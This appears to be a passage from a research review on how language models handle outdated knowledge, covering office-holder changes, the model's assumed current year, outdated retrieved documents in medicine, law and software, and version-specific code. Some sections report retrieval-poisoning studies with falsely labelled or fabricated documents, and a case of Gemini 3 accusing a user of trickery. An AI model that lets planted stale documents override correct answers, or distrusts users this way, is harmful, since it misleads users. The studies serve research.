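$$s(a_{\text{old}}, q) > s(a_{\text{new}}, q)$$

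$$s(a_{\text{new}}, q_t) \gg s(a_{\text{old}}, q_t)$$

$$s(a_{\text{new}}, q_t) \geq -3$$

The model must favour the old name when the question has no date and clearly favour the new one when it has one. The third condition treats the model as not knowing the new name if its score is below -3, which corresponds to an average probability of about 5 per cent per token. This filter is imperfect because the later parts of a familiar name are easy to predict from its beginning.

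Depending on the model, 28 to 66 per cent of the cases passed the filter, and 4 to 10 per cent of those were conflicts. The models favoured the old name in 53 to 54 per cent of all cases, so conflicts account for only about 2 per cent of the smallest model's outdated preferences and 13 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's. In most of the rest, even with the date added, the model did not favour the new name clearly enough to show that it knew the name.

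Hossain and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the network the preference changes. They ran the model on the dated question and saved its internal state at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. They then ran it on the undated question and replaced the state at the same point with the saved one. Patching the most effective layer switched the preferred answer from old to new in 72 to 85 per cent of the conflicts.

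The most effective layers were in the upper part of each network, and in Llama-3.1-8B the last layer was best. By that point a model has mostly determined the next token, so copying the state largely copies the answer. The experiment shows that the newer answer is available inside the model, but it explains less about why the model usually gives the older one. One possible reason is that the older answer appears more often in the training text, which Hossain and colleagues did not test directly.

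A simpler remedy is to begin the question with a date, such as "In 2024:". This produced the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of conflicts, though the researchers had selected only conflicts where a similar cue had already worked. Telling the model to give the most up-to-date fact worked in only 15 to 42 per cent. A detector trained on the models' internal states could not reliably identify which questions involved a conflict.

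These results compare the probabilities of two names supplied in advance. When the base models wrote freely, they often named no one, and no method reliably produced the newer name. The Vietnamese address test, in which adding a date also produced the newer answer, is better evidence that the problem affects models people use.

### What year a model takes it to be

The correct answer to a question about the current president depends on today's date. A language model has to rely on its training for the date unless its input includes it or the model can look it up. Van Adrichem and colleagues traced how this happens in OLMo 2, whose training data are public. Before the 1-billion-parameter version was trained on example conversations, ten prompts about the current year produced answers averaging 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, all ten produced 2023, the most common year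 in those conversations.

Shifting every year in the conversations by a fixed number shifted the model's answer by almost the same amount. A model therefore dates the present close to its training data, because those data were written as if that time were the present. The gap between that date and the actual one grows for as long as people use the model.

Google's Gemini 3 is a well-known example. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it on 17 November 2025, a day before its release, its replies denied that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reported that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Its replies accused Karpathy of trickery and acknowledged the correct date only after it could search the web.

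Telling a model the date is not always enough. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a session in which the model's instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model treated a newsletter about recent events as fiction, partly because of that date. In a Google forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date on the consumer website but a date in May 2024 in Google's developer tool. Another user said this was because only the website let the model look up the date. These are individual reports and don't show how often the problem occurs.

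Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the effect of stating a year more systematically. They trained a version of OLMo 2 with the year in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and then tested it on all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model named the stated year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7 per cent of the tests, so a model can give the right year when asked and still write as if it were another. Most of these years are far from any date a user would supply, however, and the tenses did match when the prompt said 2029.

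The software that formats input for many open models automatically inserts the date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, varied this date on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, where it should make no difference. When they changed it from one random date to another between 2024 and 2026, a median of 6.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. Total scores moved by only about 2 points because most switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 per cent of answers, about as many as a routine change in how many questions the computer processes at once.

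Zahran and colleagues examined eleven evaluation tools and leaderboards, and none fixes the date by default. If an evaluator reruns a 2024 test in 2026 with one of these models, the software may put a 2026 date before time-sensitive questions whose answer key describes 2024.

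## What does an outdated document do to a model that knew the right answer?

A language model that answers a question correctly on its own can switch to an old answer when its prompt includes an outdated document. Operators of RAG systems usually add documents to fill gaps in what the model learned in training, but sometimes a document is less current than what the model learned. To measure the harm, researchers have to ask every question with and without the document, so that they don't count errors the model would have made anyway.

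### Old and new versions of Wikipedia

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) turned changes in Wikipedia into test questions. They compared monthly copies of the encyclopedia from June to November 2024 and found about 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed. Simple rules removed three quarters of the pairs, including those with only spelling corrections. A small language model, trained on about 2,000 hand-labelled pairs, then removed most of the rest, where only the wording had changed. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a question for each remaining pair, with one answer from the old sentence and one from the new. For example, the Master of the Horse changed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde. This produced 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Some are not useful, such as one that asks after which match the Jamaican football team's player statistics were correct.

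A correct answer scores +1, "unsure" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores -1. The reported score is therefore the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowers it by twice as much as it lowers accuracy.

In the main test, the prompt gave today's date and the date of each passage, and asked for an up-to-date answer. The table shows scores for prompts with three passages. The first column has the current passage and two irrelevant ones. In the other columns, an outdated passage replaces one of the irrelevant ones.

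| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage, most relevant first | Outdated passage, newest first | Outdated passage, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.7 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 48.2 | 49.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1 | 34.6 | 6.7 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 88.4 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 68.3 |

Ouyang and colleagues report a loss of at least 20 per cent even when the current passage is present. Eleven of the twelve comparisons here show a drop of 20 points or more. The exception is Llama-3.1-70B, which lost only 9 points when the newest passage came first. Qwen2.5-7B did much better with the newest passage last. Part of the loss therefore comes from the passages' position in the prompt rather than their age.

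Models did worse with an outdated passage and no current one than with no passage. Llama-3.1-70B scored -19 without documents and -71 with an outdated passage and an irrelevant one. Without documents, however, the three open models answered "unsure" to between 62 and 97 per cent of the questions, and none got more than 10 per cent right. The facts had changed in the second half of 2024, after the Llama models' training data ended. Adding the outdated passage even raised the share of correct answers slightly, from 9 to 12 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. Its main effect was to replace "unsure" answers with wrong ones. That is bad for users, but it isn't evidence that a document can make a model give up a right answer it knew. All four models are also from 2024 and weak by current standards.

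### Counting only the answers a model had right

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured the loss of knowledge directly. The researchers collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official source had replaced one answer with another. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies. For each question, the researchers prepared one document with the current answer and one with the superseded answer, each a single line giving a year and a recommendation.

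Let $E$ be the set of questions that a model answers correctly without a document. For question $i$, $y_i^*$ is the current answer and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer after it reads the outdated document. The poisoning rate is

$$P = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i^*]$$

Questions the model missed at first do not count. An LLM judge compared each reply with the current and superseded answers and agreed with human labels on 185 of 200 replies. Replies the judge found unclear count as poisoned. Each model has its own set $E$, so the rates of two models cover different questions.

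The results depend heavily on the prompt. Some prompts presented the document neutrally as "retrieved documentation" from a given year, while others called it the "most current" documentation, which was false when the document was outdated. Some also included the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". The table shows which wording produced each of the main figures.

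| Result | Models and questions | Label on the document | Told to follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 37% poisoned | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | Neutral | No |
| 66% and 75% poisoned | The same models and questions | Neutral | Yes |
| 17% to 91% poisoned | Four open models, all four fields | "Most current" | Yes |
| 74 of 83 poisoned (89%) | GPT-5.5, medicine | Apparently "most current" | Apparently yes |
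| 97% to 100% corrected by a current document | Six open models, medical questions they had missed | "Most current" | Yes |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the instruction to follow the document. The instruction made 19 more answers wrong for each model and corrected none. Without it, the false "most current" label raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 37 to 61 per cent but hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B. The label made no detectable difference when the prompt included the instruction.

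Models lost correct answers most often in medicine, at rates of 66 to 91 per cent with the label and the instruction. The rates were 20 to 62 per cent in law, 41 to 54 per cent in platform policy and 17 to 35 per cent in software. With the neutral label and no instruction, the two small models lost 15 to 44 per cent of their correct answers outside medicine. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. GPT-5.5 lost only 16 of 79 correct answers outside medicine, although those samples are small.

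Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models use current documents almost perfectly but fail to resist outdated ones. The last row of the table is weaker support for this than it seems. The models had been prompted to follow the document, so their doing so is little evidence of judgement. The row also includes questions the models had missed, where they had no correct answer to give up, whereas the poisoning rates cover questions whose answers they knew. The difference between the two ranges therefore doesn't show how well the models could tell a current document from an outdated one.

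### How much the prompt contributes

A prompt can implicitly give the document priority. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this with news questions and passages that supported a false answer, though the passages were fabricated rather than outdated. Under the baseline prompt, the model could use both the passage and its own knowledge to give the answer it believed correct. Under a second prompt, it had to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from the passage or abstain.

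The check made the models give the false answer more often on events from before their cutoffs. GPT-5.1 gave it 43 per cent of the time with the baseline prompt and 75 per cent with the second one. For o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the share rose from 34 to 87 per cent. With the second prompt, the models had to check for relevance, sufficient evidence and internal consistency, but a well-written false passage has all three, as does a superseded guideline. The second prompt also reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92 to 63 per cent, mainly because the model abstained more often.

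A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prioritise its own knowledge. GPT-5.1 had answered 552 questions correctly under the baseline prompt but switched to the false answer under the second prompt. The third prompt restored 546 of those correct answers, and accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the baseline. The warning helped less when the model knew little. On events after its cutoff, o4-mini still gave the false answer 75 per cent of the time.

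Models also tend to accept advice in a prompt, even without a retrieved document. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented seven models with medical advice in 4,290 invented clinical scenarios. GPT-4o endorsed 90 per cent of the current advice but rejected only 40 per cent of the outdated advice. The researchers had written the outdated advice themselves, so GPT-4o was probably not just repeating an older standard from its training data. Retrieving current guidelines made every model they tried it on better at endorsing current advice, but made two small models worse at rejecting outdated advice.

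### The same document on two different dates

In the poisoning test, the current and outdated documents differ in what they recommend as well as in age. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a control that varied only the date. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document, question and answer options twice, once with a date when the recommendation was still valid and once with a later date. It should have chosen the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

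The study's measure, the applicability gap, is the share of old answers while the document was valid minus the share after it was superseded. A perfect model scores 100 points, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. Two other versions of the prompt also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table. None of these prompts told the model to follow the document.

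| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on all 50 items in both formats when the end of validity was stated, but on only 6 when given dates alone. Ahmed and colleagues infer that models have the relevant ability but do not apply it to ordinary dates.

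A simpler explanation is that the models didn't know whether or when the recommendations had been replaced. A model can't work this out from the dates of a 2015 document and a 2025 question, because many old recommendations are still in force. It has to know about the replacement and roughly when it happened, and Guan and colleagues' tests with past guidelines suggest that models are poor at this. Once the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The low scores in the first column therefore show that operators can't rely on a publication date alone, but they don't show that models ignore dates.

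A model may lose correct answers to an outdated document even if it can recognise that the document is outdated. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, though it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the same outdated documents, it lost 35 of 53 correct answers.

### Swapping the date inside the model

To see how the date affects the answer, Ahmed and colleagues used activation patching, the method Hossain and colleagues applied to changes of office-holder. They copied the model's internal state at the date's position from a run with the earlier date into a run with the later one, and vice versa. For each model, they used up to 20 items on which it already preferred the right answer at both dates.

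Copying the state moved the preference for the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Logits are the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each answer. Changing the date in the prompt moved the preference by 23.07 and 7.78. The close match is expected, because the researchers copied the state at the first layer, where doing so is almost the same as changing the date. Copying the state around the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect.

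The date began to influence the point where the model produces its answer only in the middle and later layers. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, accounted for much of this effect at first. Ahmed and colleagues selected the most influential heads on 10 items and confirmed many of them on 10 others. The same heads also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. In one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, they accounted for 39 per cent of the total effect in the validity task, 36 per cent in the date comparison and 35 per cent in the number task. The models seem to use a general mechanism for comparing quantities, which is consistent with their success when the end date was stated. Since the experiment used only items on which the models succeeded, it cannot explain why they fail on others.

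### When the old and new versions are both present

Real searches often return several versions of a page, and each version may have more than one date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page. Each version had a revision date, which showed when it was last edited, and a collection date, which showed when it was copied. Only the revision date helps identify the newer text, since copying an old page today doesn't update it. For the hockey player Jordan Harris, the older version named the Columbus Blue Jackets as his team, and the newer version named the Boston Bruins.

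The question asked for his team on 16 July 2025. Oh and colleagues labeled one version of the page as collected on 16 July and the other on 17 July, then swapped the dates. On 595 such pages, the five open models lost 38 to 51 percentage points of accuracy when the older version had the date that matched the question. They mostly switched to the older answer. On a separate set of 128 pages, they still lost 38 to 51 points when explicitly told not to choose by collection date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost less than 3 points on those pages.

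Models do better when the prompt says plainly which version is newer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied 1,709 changes between successive versions of medical guidelines. In three conditions, they gave the model only the clinical topic, the topic with the old recommendation, or the topic with the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The main results come from the third condition, in which the prompt asked the model to update the old recommendation, so they show how well models carry out an update but don't measure the harm from an old recommendation alone.

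GPT-5 graded the responses on whether they reflected the change, were clinically correct and included every important part of the revision.

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included every important part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The models left something out, such as a condition on which patients should receive a treatment, more often than they repeated old advice. Two doctors reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses and judged 144 incomplete. They considered 61 of those clinically wrong. Even this small model wrongly kept outdated content in only 5.9 per cent of its responses. Nearly a third of the changes were additions to a guideline, which often left little old advice to keep, but the rate was no higher than 10.7 per cent for any type of change.

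Telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent of responses and raised clinical correctness by 2.4 points. The instruction did not measurably increase the share of complete answers. A better prompt can therefore remove some outdated advice, but the recommendations may still omit part of the revision.

### Filtering out old documents before the model reads them

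Ahmed and colleagues also tried to stop outdated documents from reaching the model. For each question, the search collection held one current document and two outdated ones. A re-ranker, a program that reorders search results, gave each document $d$ a score for question $q$:

$$s(d,q) = 0.5 \times \text{similarity}(d,q) + 0.5 \times \text{recency}(d) + 0.1 \times \text{supersession}(d)$$

Similarity measures how close the document is in meaning to the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and supersession is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about replacement.

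With correct dates, this reduced the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. More than half of the answers were still wrong in every case. These rates appear to cover all 187 medical and legal questions, including those the models would have missed anyway, so they are not comparable with the earlier poisoning rates. (The researchers kept 1,496 answers, which is exactly 187 questions for two models, two ranking methods and two date conditions.)

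Without dates, the re-ranker made little difference. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document in any field, so it performed worse than ordinary search. A company could create this problem by accident if it copied old files into a new system and recorded the copying date as the publication date.

Favouring recent documents can push current information out of the top search results even when the dates are right. In *HoH*, Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour newer pages. The share of questions with an outdated version among the top five results fell from 88 to 50 per cent, but the share with a current version also fell, from 87 to 70 per cent, presumably because newer pages on other subjects moved up the list. Recency is also a poor substitute for validity because an old document may still be in force, as with the internet standards in Shah and colleagues' test.

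### Do deployed systems behave this way?

The one-line documents in the poisoning test are much simpler than what most RAG systems retrieve. A real guideline gives reasons and exceptions, and may carry a notice that another has replaced it. This extra detail could make the guideline more persuasive or easier to recognise as outdated. Ouyang and colleagues used real Wikipedia passages and still found large losses, but mostly on facts the models did not know. Jiang and colleagues also used real passages, from BoolQ, but tested small, old models.

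The operator's instructions probably matter even more. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers when it was apparently told to follow the document, and an assistant that has to answer only from company documents is in much the same position. If the operator supplies documents without that instruction, the closest figures are the 30 and 37 per cent from two small models.

Lai and Huang's results allow a rough estimate for a stronger model, GPT-5.1. Without a passage, it correctly answered 1,422 of 1,825 questions on events before its cutoff and missed 403. With a fabricated news passage and the baseline prompt, it gave the false answer to about 779. Even if these included all 403 it had missed, the other 376 or so were questions it had answered correctly without the passage. The passages therefore misled it on at least roughly 26 per cent of the questions it knew. Outdated documents might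 have a different effect from fabricated news, since a model may have read about the change that made them outdated.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the newest models in these studies, had encouraging results when the collection dates were swapped. However, their prompts included both versions of the page. Without the pages, they could answer only 22 and 8 per cent of the questions, respectively, at the higher of two reasoning settings, so they were mostly choosing between two documents. When a system retrieves only the outdated version, the model can compare it only with its own knowledge.

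The overall effect of retrieval also depends on how many of the retrieved documents are outdated. Suppose that current documents would correct $G$ of a model's answers, outdated ones would spoil $L$, and a share $s$ of the documents is outdated. If current documents never spoil a correct answer, as in Ahmed and colleagues' medical test, retrieval lowers accuracy when

$$s > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Qwen2.5-7B was told to follow the document on 87 medical questions. Current documents corrected 35 of its wrong answers ($G$), and outdated ones made it lose 39 correct answers ($L$), so retrieval lowers its accuracy once more than 47 per cent of the documents are outdated. If GPT-5.5 answered the same 87 questions, it had only 4 wrong answers to correct and lost 74 correct ones, which puts its threshold at about 5 per cent. A collection that helps a weak model can therefore make a strong one less accurate.

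## When is the superseded version the right one to use?

Deleting every superseded document from a collection would protect users from old medical advice, but it would also remove texts that lawyers and programmers still need. Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened, which may be years before the trial. A program runs against the installed version of each software library, so the newest documentation may not apply. Developers often fix, or "pin", that version so that an update can't break their code.

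### Two German cases

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests five models on 312 questions about German statutes whose answers depend on the date of the facts. In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025, and the tenant objects by email ten days later. The landlord rejects the objection because it is not a signed letter. Section 574b of the German Civil Code required a handwritten signature until 1 January 2025, when it began accepting objections in "text form", which includes email. The tenant's objection is therefore valid, but the same email would have been invalid two months earlier.

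In another question, a police officer stops a motorist on 3 March 2017, smells alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. At the time, section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure required a judge's order unless the delay would endanger the investigation, so the officer acted unlawfully. An amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets the police order the sample themselves for certain traffic offences, including drunk driving, so the officer's order would be lawful under the current text.

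A model that always applies the newest law will get the tenant's case right if it knows about the amendment, but it will get the motorist's case wrong.

Prior and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the questions from successive versions of six statutes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 drafts and accepted 312. Of these, 115 depend on amendments newer than the training data of the two models that answered the questions. The other 197 need a superseded version of at least one provision, and 84 of those combine several provisions.

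### What a date filter adds

Each model answered in four settings: without documents, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval from a collection of dated statutes. Both retrieval systems first took the date from the question and discarded every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. One then searched by similarity of meaning, while the other let the model pick provisions from the statute's table of contents. The table shows the percentage of questions for which an LLM judge gave the legal outcome full marks. It leaves out questions that combine several provisions.

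| Model | Version needed | No documents | Web search | Date filter and similarity | Date filter and contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |

Every model did better with date-filtered retrieval than with web search, in both directions. On the questions that combine several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26, 64, 74 and 79 per cent in the same four settings.

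The scores without documents are hard to interpret. Many questions have only two possible outcomes, so a model can be right by luck. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40 per cent of the outcomes right, but the judge gave its reasoning full marks on none of the questions. The prompt also told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, though this setting provided none, and to decline if they had too little information. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions in the table. It was right on 40 of the 88 it answered, or 45 per cent, so the prompt accounts for part of its low score.

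Prior and colleagues also removed the date filter for some of the questions. They report that accuracy dropped substantially but give no figure, so their table shows the combined benefit of the filter and a well-organised collection of statutes.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tests how the version of a law given to a model affects its answers. The 209 questions ask for figures in French tax law on a particular date. Articles keep their numbers when the figures change. For example, the standard corporate tax rate under article 219 fell in steps from 33⅓ per cent in 2018 to 25 per cent in 2022. Eleven models answered on average 2.7 per cent of the questions correctly when given the current version of the right article, and 99.1 per cent when given the version in force on the date in question. A complete system that had to find the article and then choose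 the version by date answered 98.3 per cent correctly.

The 2.7 per cent is low partly because Cymbler and colleagues dropped questions that any of the models could answer from memory, and almost all questions whose answers still appeared in the current text. The experiment shows that models can use the right version once they have it, but not how often an ordinary legal assistant would give a wrong answer.

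Web search may also work less well for older law. Prior and colleagues split the questions that need superseded versions by whether their facts fall before or after 30 October 2014. With web search, outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the later facts, while the other settings showed no significant difference. They attribute this to search engines favouring fresh content, though they call their evidence for recency bias "mixed". However, both groups of questions need a superseded version, so a search that returned only current law should do badly on both. Another possible explanation is that the law of 2005 is harder to find online than the law of 2020.

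### Knowing the old law but applying the new

Court records from China provide stronger evidence that models favour newer law. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply those statutes to many earlier events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half based on the older statutes and half on the Code. Each model read the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that applied. Its score was the number of provisions it named in the right version, divided by the number that either it or the court named.

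In repeated samples of 100 new-law and 100 old-law cases, all nine models scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. For each model, between 69 and 94 per cent of errors, weighted by case, came from applying the Code where an older statute governed, and at most 14 per cent came from the opposite mistake.

The models had learned something about the older law. When asked whether a provision came from the Code or an earlier statute, they were right 88 to 100 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They also correctly answered more than 80 per cent of 16 questions about the transition rules. Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine, where GPT-5 often gave newer advice when asked about an earlier year.

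Huang and colleagues then added a short reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the law applies retroactively, without saying which version to choose. On old-law cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from about 0.14 to between 0.47 and 0.50, depending on how much reasoning it used. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, rose from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from below 0.03 to only between 0.10 and 0.13. Because this comparison used only old-law cases, it can't show whether the reminder made the models more careful about dates or just more inclined to choose older law.

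The date of the facts does not always determine which version of the law applies. A dispute may involve events with different dates, such as a guarantee signed in 2016 and a lawsuit decided in 2023, and someone has to decide which event matters legally. Chinese courts can also apply a newer provision to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law or to protect the parties better. A filter that reads one date from the question would miss these exceptions.

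### Overruled precedents

Courts can also change the law by overruling an earlier decision, so that later courts no longer have to follow it. A model has to recognise that this has happened before it can judge which precedent applies. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. Each prompt included the full overruling opinion, typically about 17,600 words long.

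The models had three tasks: name the overruled case, confirm that the later case had overruled the earlier one, and reject the impossible claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the true claim | Reject the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 | 75 | 100 |
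| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 42 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 6 | 63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 1 | 97 |

GPT-5 answered "false" to 55 of the 236 true claims, although the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier case each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236. Qwen3 scored 97 per cent on the reversed claims but confirmed only 1 per cent of the true ones. The correct answer to every reversed claim was "false", so a model could get full marks on those without reading the opinion.

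Accuracy was also lower for older cases. GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82 per cent of the pairs decided since 1954, but in only 35 per cent (6 of 17) of those decided before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 75 to 65 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language and citation style of old opinions are difficult for models. The models had the text in front of them, so these results are better evidence of how well they read old opinions than of whether they would use newer law.

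### When only the date label changes

A search system may favour recent text before a model starts to answer. Some systems use a language model to re-rank search results, and *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests how seven such models respond to dates. Each model first ranked 100 passages for a search query. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage, in one-year steps from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the last, and the model ranked the passages again.

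After the dates were added, the average year of the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and query set. One passage moved 95 places. Each place corresponded to one year, so a rise of 4.8 years means the new top ten had previously ranked an average of 4.8 places lower than the old top ten.

This design probably overstates the preference for recent text. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them had to make the top ten newer, even if the model ignored the dates and ranked inconsistently. Ranking the passages again without dates would show how much of the shift comes from inconsistency.

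A second experiment used pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. Four models each chose one passage from each pair as more relevant. The researchers then labelled that passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. On average, the models switched in 9 per cent (Qwen2.5-72B) to 25 per cent (Llama-3-8B) of pairs. Here too, some choices between equally good passages might have changed with any added text. The researchers could have checked this by giving the preferred passage the newer date in half the pairs. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. Within each family, the larger models were mostly less affected.

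Even a weak preference for recent dates could matter in legal search. Successive versions of a provision often differ by a single number, so the date label could decide which one a search system ranks first.

### Writing code for an older library

Many software projects use old releases on purpose. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 files in which public projects list the libraries they need, and found that many pin releases several years old. They then tested 13 models on 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three Python libraries for scientific computing. Some functions were the same in all the releases tested, while others had been added, removed or given different arguments.

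The benchmark has three tasks: filling in a missing function call in real code written for a known release, naming a function from its description, and listing from memory the arguments a function takes in a particular release. In the main tests, the models had no tools and did no extended reasoning. The table shows average scores for the best model from each family, plus GPT-5.5.

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Difference |
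|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

On changed functions, most models did worse the newer the release was. In the Chinese court cases, by contrast, they did worse on the older law. Models therefore don't favour the newest version in every field. They may know new library releases less well because programmers have published less code that uses them.

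When Cipollone and colleagues added a description of the missing function to the prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points. Adding the release number did not raise it further, and they conclude that models are largely "version-oblivious". But 82 to 85 per cent of the functions in this task, depending on the library, were the same in every release, so the release number could not have changed the right answer for those functions. The scoring at this stage also checked only the function's name, which often stays the same when its arguments change.

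*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems in which the library version matters, because each involves a change that can break existing code. A program runs the model's answer in the specified release. One problem requires a chart made with Seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the old argument `bw` and failed the test, because this release uses `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead. The best models of the time solved 48 to 51 per cent of the problems. GPT-4.1 solved 63.4 per cent, up from 48.5, when it could see the error from a sample test and try again, so a coding agent that runs its own code can correct some of these mistakes.

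A fairer comparison between old and new releases gives a model the same tasks in both. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) did this with 316 Python tasks. Without any information about the installed libraries, three models solved 25 to 32 per cent of the tasks with older releases and 35 to 41 per cent with newer ones. Telling the models the library and its version raised the scores with older releases by 2 to 4 points. Supplying relevant source code from the installed libraries helped more, raising the score of one model, Kimi-K2.5, from 31.5 to 37.7 per cent with older releases and from 41.4 to 46.3 per cent with newer ones.

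A third possibility is that the old function still works. Developers call a function deprecated when they advise against using it, often because they plan to remove it. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) gives code a lenient score, which accepts deprecated functions, and a strict score, which does not. On tasks that involved moving code to another version, one customised model scored 80 per cent under the lenient rule and 50 per cent under the strict one. The right choice depends on whether the user needs the code to keep working after the next update.

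An old version number in an agent's code may also be deliberate. *YUL* (2026) reports that coding agents that rely on memory usually choose outdated releases, but that some of these choices are sound. For example, two agents picked an older release of a Go library because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the computer had. A grader that marked every old release as a mistake would penalise these agents for checking which releases the computer could support.

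### Testing both directions

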